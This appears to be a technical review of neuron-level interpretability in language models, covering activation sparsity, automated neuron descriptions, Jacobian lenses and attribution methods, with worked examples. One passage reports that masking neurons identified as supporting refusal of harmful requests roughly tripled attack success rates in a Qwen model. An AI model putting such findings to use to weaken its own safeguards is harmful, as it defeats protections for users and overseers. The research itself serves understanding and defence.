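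Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at Goodfire, published the technical companion in November. In its best-known result, described earlier, removing the weakest 92.2% of activations raised the model's average prediction error by 2.9%. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each MLP block contains many small groups of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

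According to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to the paper, the experts chosen for a token have 4,096 neurons in each layer, and Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the rest to zero. If the model's average error was 2.00 before this, a 2.9% rise would make it about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability.

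This result is impressive, but it isn't quite evidence that a neuron's top examples can stand in for the rest of its activations. The experiment ranks different neurons against one another on the same token, whereas a list of top examples ranks one neuron's activations across many tokens. Suppose one neuron has a maximum activation of 40 and another a maximum of 4. On a token where 320 neurons have activations above 4, the experiment sets the second neuron to zero even if it is at its maximum. It may keep the first neuron at an activation of 8, which is a fifth of that neuron's maximum and far too weak to appear in its list of top examples.

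They also found that neurons have most of their influence on later layers when their activations are above their 97th percentile or below their 3rd. This supports ignoring the activations in between, but the remaining 6% is still far more than a list of top activations shows. For a neuron that has processed a million tokens, 6% is 60,000 activations, and a list of twenty shows one in 3,000 of them. Many lists also leave out the negative extreme.

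### What the new descriptions can predict

Tigges and colleagues had research agents, which are language models that run their own experiments, write descriptions of the neurons. They then tested how much a judge model could do with only the description.

It could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy because most random passages have nothing to do with the neuron's subject, so even a description that is somewhat too broad would separate the two groups. "2001" went unnoticed for the same reason. A harder test would use passages that closely resemble the activating ones but don't activate the neuron.

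The figure of 73% comes from a more informative test. The researchers ablate the neuron and measure how much worse the model's predictions get. Then they replace the missing activations with ones the judge model simulates from the description, and measure how much of the damage this undoes. The percentage is a share of only the damage that can be undone. Suppose the ablation raises the average error from 2.000 to 2.010, and at most 0.008 of that increase can be undone. Recovering 73% of the 0.008 would bring the error down to about 2.004, which undoes 58% of the total damage.

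Unlike a correlation, this score falls if the predicted activations have the wrong size, and it falls most when the mistakes affect the model's predictions. It would have shown the difference between activations of 40 and 0.04. But it covers only the neuron's high activations, where Tigges and colleagues found descriptions to be most precise, and it measures the damage from losing one neuron. A good score therefore doesn't show that a network would still work if simulated activations replaced thousands of neurons at once, since small errors could add up.

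The descriptions could also be used to write new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that the descriptions are good, but it also means that the top examples from even a very large corpus don't show a neuron's maximum activation.

### Does the result hold for other models and other text?

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in a single model. The group posting as inneratom-ai ran a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. They allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and looked for the smallest share of neurons each model could keep on each token. Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they have no router and use all their neurons on every token.

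The share was much higher than 8% in Google's dense Gemma 3 models, falling from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. It also fell with size in the other three dense families. But larger models have so many more neurons that the number of neurons needed still went up.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
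| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The falling share and the rising number are both correct, and which one matters depends on the purpose. The share shows whether most activations on a token are negligible, but anyone hoping to read everything that matters on a token would have to go through the full number. At 286,000 activations per token, that is too many for a person to read.

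inneratom-ai also recounted the Goodfire model. It has a shared expert that is active on every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left that expert untouched. Counting its neurons too, inneratom-ai found that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons and not 8%. When they ranked all the neurons together, 12% was enough to stay within the 2.9% limit. So the original finding survives in a weaker form for this model.

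In mixture-of-experts models, the router sorts tokens before they reach the experts, which can make the experts' neurons look unusually selective. Each neuron receives only some of the tokens, and its strongest activations fall on few distinct ones. When inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity comes from the sorting. Inneratom-ai had not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token is being processed, so the same may not be true of it.

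The counts in the table probably overestimate how many neurons a model needs, because the neurons were chosen by activation strength. A strong activation can have little effect, so choosing neurons by effect might require fewer. According to inneratom-ai, the research lab Transluce showed in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be both small and faithful.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises a different objection by asking what text the Goodfire results came from. The author points out that researchers want interpretability mainly for cases where a model does something unexpected, and lists kinds of text that might give different results, including patterns the model has to learn from the prompt itself, gibberish, rare tokens that cause strange behaviour, system prompts and jailbreaks. The author also proposes a standard that an explanation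 should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn by reading the prompt.

The post reports no experiment, so it isn't evidence that the descriptions fail on such text, but BERT's neuron 221 is a good reason to check. An average over ordinary text can stay low even if a small class of unusual prompts depends heavily on activations missing from the summary.

### Weak activations and the number of jobs

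The number of jobs we find for a neuron also depends on how far below its strongest activations we look. Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata warns that these percentages vary with the threshold for counting weak activations. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to things like stories about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. With a strict threshold, each neuron counts as responding to one concept. With a lower threshold it counts as responding to several, and a researcher then has to decide whether steam engines are part of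 the same concept as the Titanic.

The threshold can also be set either as a fraction of the maximum activation or as a percentile. Suppose a neuron's maximum activation over a million tokens is 40. A researcher who studies activations above half the maximum might find 200 of them, while one who studies the top 1% would find 10,000. The two could attribute different numbers of functions to the neuron, even though both described their evidence correctly.

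According to Cammarata, a neuron's weaker responses usually develop from its main one. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then during training grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". If that's typical, a description based on the strongest activations is incomplete but still related to the neuron's other responses. That would be a much milder failure than the one in BERT, where the three lists had nothing in common. The neurons with unrelated labels in different activation ranges are exceptions, but they came from image networks.

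Some of a neuron's apparent functions are artifacts of the measuring tool. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only the words before each activation, which didn't show that the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next.

### What makes a neuron fire and what it adds

Descriptions written from top examples concern a neuron's inputs, and they can miss the inputs that activate it most strongly. The automatic description of the "John" neuron from the first section, for example, never mentions the name. Shone and Dunlap report that only this neuron's negative activations occur when the gate is open (positive). Its positive activations must then come from a negative gate, where SiLU is never below −0.28, so they will usually be small. A list of its highest positive activations would look like a list of top examples but would leave out every case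 in which the neuron activates strongly.

Correcting the sign wouldn't be enough, because a list of the most negative activations could include passages about hacking and passages about the Bible, and the word the neuron promotes in both might not appear in any of them.

Neurons also appear to have fewer jobs when judged by their outputs rather than their inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. This is compatible with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because the same output can be useful in several situations.

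The input and output tests in the first section showed that neither kind of description can replace the other. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a follow-up on practical uses, describes a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how strongly it fires and its output vector determines the direction in which it pushes. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using both kinds of evidence. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Their output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

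The tokens that explain an activation can also be far from the token where the neuron fires. Arora and colleagues call the assumption that they are nearby "locality bias." They took 128 random neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and estimated how much each earlier token had contributed to the neurons' strongest activations. The eight preceding tokens explained these activations well only in the first three layers. Neurons can also affect predictions made at later tokens. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to a prediction was at an earlier token than the one where the model made the prediction.

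Their system, ADAG, therefore writes two descriptions for each group of neurons. The first describes the earlier tokens that drive the group, and the second describes the next words the group promotes or suppresses. ADAG extends simulation scoring to the second description. The simulator gets the description, the text and a few candidate next words, and predicts how the group affects each candidate's score.

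They tested this on eight groups of neurons that people had already identified, using questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The descriptions written by language models had an average correlation of 0.77 for inputs and 0.81 for outputs, compared with 0.78 and 0.65 for human-written ones. Scores varied widely between groups. For the group that promotes "Austin", the language model's description scored only 0.44 on inputs and 0.60 on outputs. ADAG also keeps the best-scoring of several candidate descriptions, which somewhat inflates the scores.

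### Reading an output vector with the J-lens

The static score from the first section doesn't account for later layers. It can be badly wrong for a neuron in an early layer, because later layers may transform its output vector before the model makes its prediction.

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced, includes an estimate of what the later layers do. A small change to the residual stream at one layer produces changes in the final layer, at the same token and at later ones. A matrix of gradients, the Jacobian, describes how each number in the final layer would respond. The method calculates these matrices for many pairs of tokens in a thousand prompts and averages them into one matrix J for each layer. Then:

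score of a word = word's vector · (J × output vector)

If J leaves every vector unchanged, this is just the static score. In a residual stream of only two numbers, a neuron with output vector (1, 0) has a static score of 0 for a word whose vector is (0, 1), so the neuron seems unrelated to the word. But if the later layers, on average, preserve both numbers and also add 0.8 times the first to the second, J turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.8), and the word's score is 0.8.

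Sorting all the words by score gives a readable list. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens this way to interpret neurons' output vectors. If a neuron's activation is negative, as with "John", the words it promotes are at the bottom of the list.

Averaging gradients across prompts is meant to separate a vector's general tendency to make the model produce a word from whatever else the model is doing in a particular prompt. But averaging also hides differences between contexts. If a vector raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is zero, so the word doesn't appear at the top of the list even though the vector has a large effect on its score in every context.

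Most neurons fire strongly in only a small part of ordinary text, while J averages over all of it. The list therefore shows what a neuron's output vector would do in a typical context, which may differ from what it does in the contexts where the neuron is active. The method also covers only words that are single tokens, and in roughly the first third of the layers its lists are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret.

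An equal-weight average is also sensitive to a few extreme gradients. Suppose a vector raises the score of "John" by 0.1 at 99 positions, and the gradient is −50 at one other position. The average is about −0.4, so the lens shows the vector suppressing "John", even though it promotes the word at 99 of the 100 positions.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions have very noisy gradients that spoil the average, and they developed the J++ lens in response. It sorts the activations in each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor lists. The J++ lens also calculates the gradients differently and filters out spurious words. In their preliminary tests, it was more reliable than the J-lens at finding the intermediate concepts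 a model uses in its reasoning.

Discarding bad clusters fixes the problem with the gradient of −50, but not the case in which a vector has opposite effects in two equally good sets of contexts, because the J++ lens still produces a single matrix per layer. To find out which effect a neuron had on a particular prompt, a researcher needs a calculation for that prompt.

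## How is a neuron's contribution calculated, and why do methods disagree?

To calculate a neuron's contribution on a particular prompt, researchers first choose a single number from the network's output to explain, such as one word's score or the difference between two words' scores. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, for example, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the start of a sentence, such as "The parents", and used the score of "are" minus the score of "is". A neuron's contribution is its share of that number, or of the number's change from a baseline. Methods use different formulas to calculate this share, so they can give different contributions for the same neuron in the same forward pass.

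### Output vectors and gradients

The simplest score ignores the chosen output. It is the distance the neuron moves the residual stream:

score = |activation| × length of the output vector

The baseline is zero, at which the neuron adds nothing, and one forward pass gives the score for every neuron. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a version of this score to look for neurons that help models refuse harmful requests. They averaged each neuron's activation over a set of harmful requests, multiplied the average by the neuron's output vector and took the length of the result. They kept the top 3% of neurons in each layer, then dropped any that also ranked high on harmless inputs. Masking the remaining neurons in a Qwen model raised the success rate of attacks from 19.6% to 58.4% when the harm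 was mainly in the text. Masking random neurons had a much smaller effect, so even this score can find neurons that affect a model's behavior.

Measuring a neuron's contribution by its length ignores its direction. Suppose two neurons have output vectors (3, 4) and (−3, −4), and both have an activation of 2. Each moves the residual stream by a distance of 10, but together they don't move it at all. Averaging a neuron's activations before calculating the length can also make its contribution look too small, because positive and negative values cancel.

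To bring in the chosen output, let g be its gradient with respect to the residual stream at the point where the neuron adds its vector. Raising the activation by 1 adds one more copy of the output vector, so the output's slope with respect to the activation is the dot product of the output vector and g. Multiplying by the activation gives:

activation × gradient = activation × (output vector · g)

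If g is (0.3, −0.1), the dot products for the two neurons are 0.5 and −0.5, and their contributions are +1 and −1. A neuron with the output vector (1, 3) would contribute nothing at any activation, because 0.3 − 0.3 is 0. For neurons in the same layer and at the same token, the length-based score is therefore a kind of upper limit on what a neuron could contribute, reached if its output vector pointed in the same direction as g.

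Activation × gradient estimates how much the neuron adds to the output compared with an activation of zero. To use another baseline, we first subtract it from the activation. The method assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation, which can be badly wrong.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard example, the function F = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). F rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so activation × gradient is 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower F from 1 to 0. Researchers call this saturation.

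Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) warn in *How Important Is a Neuron?* that the opposite error also occurs. For F = ReLU(x − 1) at x = 1.1, the output is only 0.1, but the slope is 1, so activation × gradient is 1.1, eleven times the output.

### Following the output from the baseline

Integrated gradients deals with both errors by averaging the slope over the whole way from the baseline a₀ to the activation a:

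contribution = (a − a₀) × ∫₀¹ F′(a₀ + t(a − a₀)) dt

In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 for the second half. The average slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the input change of 2 gives 1, the real change in F. (Walker and colleagues print the answer as 2, which would require a slope of 1 along the whole path.) In the other example, the slope is 1 for only the last eleventh of the path, so the result is 1.1 × 1/11 = 0.1.

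A computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. Arora and colleagues used 10 backward passes, while *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), gives 20 to 300 steps as typical.

The formula doesn't specify what the other neurons do as one neuron's activation changes. If the rest of the layer is held fixed, the slopes add up to the exact effect of ablating that neuron to its baseline, which a single extra forward pass would also measure. Changing all the neurons in a layer together takes only one set of passes per layer, but it gives different contributions if the neurons interact.

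The baseline matters at least as much. For "The parents", Arora and colleagues used each neuron's activation on "The parent" as its baseline. A neuron with the same activation on both then has a contribution of zero, as with the prompts about France and Italy. When they had no matched sentence, they used a baseline of zero, which could give the same neuron a large contribution.

In a real forward pass, a neuron's activation doesn't move in a straight line. If we fade a photograph in from a black image, some neurons rise early, others late, and some rise and fall again. Dhamdhere and colleagues introduced conductance to follow neurons along that route. For an input made up of numbers xᵢ (such as pixels) with baseline values x̄ᵢ, it is:

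conductance = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(∂a/∂xᵢ) dt

∂a/∂xᵢ measures how much the neuron's activation a changes with the input xᵢ, and ∂F/∂a measures how much the output F changes with a. Summing over every pixel was so slow that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their experiments to 100 images.

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that the sum over pixels is unnecessary. Each pixel changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x̄ᵢ as t goes from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, multiplying these rates by ∂a/∂xᵢ and adding them up gives the rate at which the activation itself changes, da/dt. So:

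conductance = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂a)(da/dt) dt

In practice, we multiply each step's gradient by the change in activation since the previous step, then add up the results. The same passes through the network give the contributions of every neuron in every layer. On a classifier for handwritten digits, this took Shrikumar and colleagues 564 seconds with 10 steps, compared with 14 seconds for multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the baseline. They say better batching would speed up the 10-step calculation.

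Leaving out da/dt can reverse the sign of a neuron's contribution. Suppose a neuron computes a = −x, the output is F = a, and x goes from 0 to 1. The output falls from 0 to −1. An earlier measure, internal influence, averages only the gradient ∂F/∂a and gives +1, while conductance gives −1.

### Passing the output back through the layers

Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it up layer by layer. Each unit has a share of the output, called its relevance, and passes it back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to how much each put in. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, gives a common version of the rule:

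Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (zⱼ ± ε)

Here aᵢwᵢⱼ is neuron i's input to unit j, and zⱼ is the sum of all inputs to unit j. The small number ε, which has the same sign as zⱼ, prevents division by zero.

Suppose a ReLU unit receives 3 from one neuron and −1 from another. Its activation is 2, and the output adds twice that activation, so the unit's relevance is 4. Ignoring ε, the first neuron gets 4 × 3/2 = 6 and the second gets 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, which sum to 4.

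Activation × gradient gives the same numbers, because each unit of input to the ReLU adds 2 to the output. Sarpong and Commey note that the two methods agree throughout any ReLU network without biases (constants added to the sums). If there are biases, they also receive relevance. In the saturation example, at x = 2, the constant 1 supplies the whole output, so it gets all the relevance and x looks irrelevant, even though the relevance adds up correctly.

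DeepLIFT, a related method, compares each unit's value with its value on a baseline input. As x goes from 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of these changes, 1/2, instead of the gradient, which is 0, so x gets a score of 1. The method needs only one backward pass. However, Shrikumar and colleagues point out that it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function, because the scores depend on how each network is built.

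Transformers contain operations for which the plain LRP rule has no answer, such as the product in a gated neuron. RelP, the method that Arora and colleagues prefer, handles them by treating parts of the network as constants. It leaves the forward pass alone and changes only how gradients flow backwards:

- SiLU(z) equals z times the sigmoid of z, and RelP freezes the sigmoid at its current value.
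- It freezes the weights with which attention mixes information from different tokens.
- It freezes the number by which the model rescales each token's vector.
- It halves the gradient that flows back to each factor of a product, which is known as the half rule.

The gated neuron from the first section, with a gate of 3 and an up value of −2, shows why these changes help. SiLU(3) is 2.86, but its slope there is 1.088, so gate × gradient gives 3 × 1.088 = 3.26, which is too large. With the sigmoid frozen at 0.953, the result is 3 × 0.953 = 2.86, which is correct. The neuron's activation is SiLU(gate) times the up value, or −5.72. Multiplying each of these two factors by its gradient gives −5.72 both times, so the total is −11.44, twice the activation. Halving gives each factor −2.86, and the total then equals the activation.

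RelP scores a neuron by multiplying the difference between its activation and the baseline by the gradient of this altered network. It takes one backward pass, whereas Arora and colleagues needed 10 for integrated gradients. In their tests, RelP was also better than integrated gradients at finding the neurons behind a behaviour. But because RelP freezes attention, its score leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing which tokens a later attention block draws on.

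The half rule is also just one way to divide a product. Hao's networks are LSTMs, an older text-processing design in which gates multiply signals. Hao treats each gate as part of the function applied to the signal, so the signal gets all the relevance. For our neuron, this rule would assign −5.72 to the up value and zero to the gate.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. With neurons as the players, we start with all of them at their baselines and switch them to their real activations one at a time, in random order, recording how much the output changes at each switch. A neuron's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders:

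Shapley value of neuron i = average over orders of [F(neurons before i, plus i) − F(neurons before i)]

According to Sarpong and Commey, Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this division meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and if two games are added together, each player's shares from the two are added too.

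The main obstacle to calculating Shapley values exactly is the amount of computation. Twenty neurons can be on or off in about a million combinations, and Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for more than twenty. Researchers therefore estimate the values by sampling random orderings of the neurons. The proof also doesn't specify what "off" means. A neuron that is off could be set to zero, to its average or to its activation on another input, and each choice leads to different Shapley values.

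| Method | Question about the neuron | Baseline | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × output-vector length | How far does it move the residual stream? | 0 | 1 forward pass |
| Activation × gradient | What does it add, if the output changes in a straight line? | 0 or a chosen activation | 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients over a layer | What does it add as the whole layer moves in a straight line? | Chosen activations | One backward pass per step, for each layer |
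| Conductance | What does it add as the input changes gradually? | A chosen input | One backward pass per step, for all layers |
| LRP | What is its share when fixed rules divide the output? | None stated, in effect 0 | 1 backward pass |
| RelP | The same, with part of the network frozen | 0 or another input's activation | 1 backward pass |
| Shapley value | What does it add on average, over all orders of switching on? | Chosen activations | Up to 2ⁿ forward passes for n neurons |

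### One forward pass, several answers

These methods disagree even on a very small network with input u, two neurons h1 = u and h2 = u², and output y = h1·h2. When u = 1, both activations and the output are 1. At the baseline u = 0, all three are 0, so the change in output to explain is 1.

If y = h1 × h2 and both neurons have an activation of 1, the slope of y with respect to each neuron is the other neuron's activation, which is 1. Activation × gradient therefore gives 1 for each neuron. Zero ablation also gives 1 for each, because setting either neuron to zero reduces the output from 1 to 0. The two contributions sum to 2, twice the output.

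To calculate conductance, we let u rise from 0 to 1. When u = t, h1 = t and h2 = t². The first neuron contributes the integral of t² × 1, which is 1/3, and the second contributes the integral of t × 2t, which is 2/3. These shares match the makeup of the output, u³, in which one factor of u comes from h1 and two come from h2.

The half rule divides activation × gradient by two, which gives each neuron 1/2. Shapley values also give each neuron 1/2. Whichever neuron switches on first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each neuron's average over the two orders is 1/2.

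| Method | h1 | h2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Zero ablation, one neuron at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, whole layer in a straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Conductance | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Half rule | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Hao's rule, with h1 as the gate | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

All seven rows use the same two activations, and each method uses them correctly. The network produces the output only when both neurons are active, and nothing in it determines how much of the output to credit to each. If h1 fails, the output falls by 1. But crediting both neurons with 1 would count the same output twice, so dividing the output between them requires a rule for splitting what they produce together.

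The methods also differ in which states of the network they consider. Ablating h2 puts the network in the state h1 = 1, h2 = 0, which no value of u can produce, and the Shapley calculation uses that state as well. Conductance uses only states that occur for some u between 0 and 1, but even states on the path between two inputs can be unrealistic. In an image classifier, for example, the path from a black image to a photograph passes through dim images that may never have appeared in training.

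When either of two neurons is enough to produce the output, ablation and activation × gradient give totals that are too small instead. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) studies a small network that computes a + b − ab. If a and b are both 1, the output is 1, and it stays at 1 if we set either of them to zero. Ablation and activation × gradient both give each neuron 0, so neither seems to matter, while integrated gradients and Shapley values again give each 1/2.

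Liu and colleagues also show how some of these scores are related. They assign a contribution to every path through a network, from an input through one neuron per layer to the output. An input's integrated gradients score is the sum of the contributions of all paths that start at that input, and a neuron's conductance is the sum for all paths that pass through that neuron. A 12-layer network with 128 neurons per layer has about 10²⁸ paths, so each neuron's score combines an enormous number of path contributions.

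The same method can give different attributions when the baseline changes. Sarpong and Commey show this with the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated gradients attributes 1/2 to each input from a baseline of (0, 0). It attributes 0 to the first and 1 to the second from a baseline of (1, 0), because only the second input differs from that baseline. They argue that this dependence is a fault only if a researcher doesn't state the baseline or presents the result as the one true attribution.

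Their survey traces most disagreements to five choices: how to define a feature's absence, the baseline, the path from the baseline, the range of perturbations, and the rule for dividing the output among units. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only if the methods made the same choices. By that standard, much of the published disagreement is unsurprising. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, but many of those methods calculated different quantities. They recommend treating a conflict as real only after checking that both methods explain the same output, use comparable baselines and have taken enough steps or samples.

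Which formula works best also depends on the task. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that activation × gradient matched the effects of ablating single image filters better than conductance did. They expected this because ablating filters one at a time is much like taking a gradient. But when they used each score to choose filters for training a new classifier, conductance did better. Across four sets of five image labels, the five filters with the highest conductance gave 69% accuracy, compared with 57% for activation × gradient and 47% for raw activation. With 20 filters, the gap between conductance and activation × gradient narrowed, with accuracies of 88% and 84%.

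### What additivity guarantees

Integrated gradients over a layer, conductance and Shapley values are additive, meaning that the contributions sum to the change in output from the baseline. These methods therefore cannot give the totals of 2 and 0 above, and a researcher can use them to state what share of the change a group of neurons accounts for, such as 40%.

The sum has to include everything that carries information forward at that stage. In a simple layered network, one whole layer is enough. In a transformer, the residual stream also carries information around each MLP block, so the conductances of one block's neurons generally don't add up to the full change. Summing over several layers would count the same effect more than once, because a neuron in layer 5 may act only through neurons in layer 6.

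Additivity is also a weak constraint, because it is a single equation and a layer of 12,288 neurons has 12,288 unknown contributions. In the example, 1/3 and 2/3 satisfy it, but so do 1/2 and 1/2, or 100 and −99.

Shrikumar and colleagues point out that additivity applies only to a layer as a whole. The contributions of all its neurons sum to the effect of ablating them together, but the contributions of a subset need not sum to the effect of ablating that subset. In our example, h1 has a Shapley value of 1/2, but ablating it removes the entire output.

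### The impossibility theorems

People often use contributions to answer "what if" questions, such as whether the output would rise if an activation were slightly higher. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores from methods that are both additive and linear, such as integrated gradients and Shapley values, can be useless for this. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone.

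A single feature x with a baseline of 0 and an actual value of 2 shows the idea behind the proof. An additive method must assign the feature F(2) − F(0), however F behaves between or near those two values.

| F(x) | F(0) | F(2) | Score | If x rises slightly from 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| x/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | F rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 3 − x | 0 | 1 | 1 | F falls |
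| Distance of x from 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | F rises |

The first three functions have the same score but behave differently, so a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature raises the output. The last function has a score of zero even though F changes with x, so a feature with a zero score can still affect the output. The score correctly gives the effect of moving x all the way to its baseline, but even this can fail when features interact, as with h1.

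The theorem holds under two assumptions. First, the question must be about a range of values around the actual one, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

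Suppose someone uses only the score to decide between two hypotheses, for instance that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. For each hypothesis, take the chance of deciding correctly on the hardest model for which it is true. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that these two chances can't sum to more than 1. Tossing a coin gives 1/2 for each, so no way of reading the score can guarantee a higher total than guessing.

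This result describes the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, with suitable baselines, the score and the slope differ in sign between 25% and 50% of the time even for very simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn at random.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to test whether raising or lowering it increased the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular way of estimating Shapley values, were close to random guessing at predicting these effects in almost every experiment. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on the tabular data. Every method was close to random on the images, but each feature was a single pixel, so this is weaker evidence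 about larger regions.

The theorems are about input features, but the part of a network after a given layer is also a function, with that layer's activations as its inputs. The same argument should therefore apply to integrated gradients over the layer's neurons, as long as that part of the network is flexible enough.

The theorem doesn't compare methods, so it doesn't prove that disagreement between them is unavoidable, although Sarpong and Commey describe it that way. Two additive methods could agree perfectly and both still fail to predict what happens when an activation changes.

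The theorem doesn't apply in several cases. If the model is linear, its slope is the same everywhere, and additive scores recover its behaviour exactly. The plain gradient isn't additive, but it is reliable for small enough changes. It failed in the saturation example because that example used the slope at x = 2 to predict what would happen at x = 0.

For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly with different values of the feature. If there is a limit to how quickly the output can change as the feature changes, enough runs will detect an effect with any desired reliability. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs can detect, with over 90% probability and no false alarms, whether changing ten pixels by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, so testing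 a single neuron at several activations takes far fewer.

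## Why can an active neuron have a small or zero contribution?

A neuron can fire strongly and still have a contribution near zero. Later layers may not respond to it on that input, or their responses may cancel out. The neuron may also affect the output, but removing it changes little because other parts of the network compensate. The activation can be equally high in all three cases, but they lead to different conclusions about whether the neuron matters.

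### No response from later layers

Suppose a network's output is b + ReLU(a − 10), where the neurons a and b have activations of 8 and 1. The ReLU gives 0, as it would for any value of a up to 10, so the output is 1 and comes entirely from b. Activation × gradient, integrated gradients and zero ablation all give a contribution of 0 for a, despite its high activation. An active neuron's contribution is also 0 when its output vector is at right angles to the gradient, as with the vector (1, 3) in the previous section.

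Melander and colleagues used a method they call contribution decomposition (CODEC) to compare activations and contributions in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For each of 50,000 images, they used integrated gradients to divide the score of the network's top class among the neurons of a layer, then added up the contributions within each channel. They measured the sparsity of activations and contributions with an index that is 0 when all channels have values of the same size and 1 when only one channel has a nonzero value. Contributions were sparser than activations in every layer they examined and grew sparser with depth, so on a typical image a small share of the channels accounts for most of the effect on the score.

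Active channels can lower the top class's score as well as raise it. In early layers, a channel that strongly raised the score at some positions tended to lower it strongly at others. In later layers this link was weaker, and more channels mainly raised the score or mainly lowered it.

Melander and colleagues also tested whether contributions are a better guide than activations to which channels a class depends on. They trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild each image's channel contributions from a few recurring patterns, called modes. For each class, they found the mode that best tracked it and removed the channels with the most weight in that mode. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two best modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but left other classes largely unaffected. When they instead kept only the chosen channels, the network could classify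 black widows and nothing else. With modes built from activations, they had to remove more channels to eliminate a class.

The gap was wider in ViT-B, a transformer that classifies images. Melander and colleagues removed the parts of its residual stream that activation modes linked most closely to a class. In the deeper half of the network, this hurt performance on other classes more than on the class itself. The most active features there carried information about the class but made the network less likely to predict it.

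CODEC also discards information. Its contributions measure effects on the top class's score only, so a channel's effects on the runner-up's score are not counted, even though lowering that score makes the top class more probable. CODEC also sums contributions over positions, so a channel with contributions of +5 at one position and −5 at another gets 0, the same as a channel that nothing downstream responds to. This matters most in early layers, where positive and negative contributions tend to occur together. Melander and colleagues also built their modes from positive contributions only, so the modes omit channels that lower a class's score.

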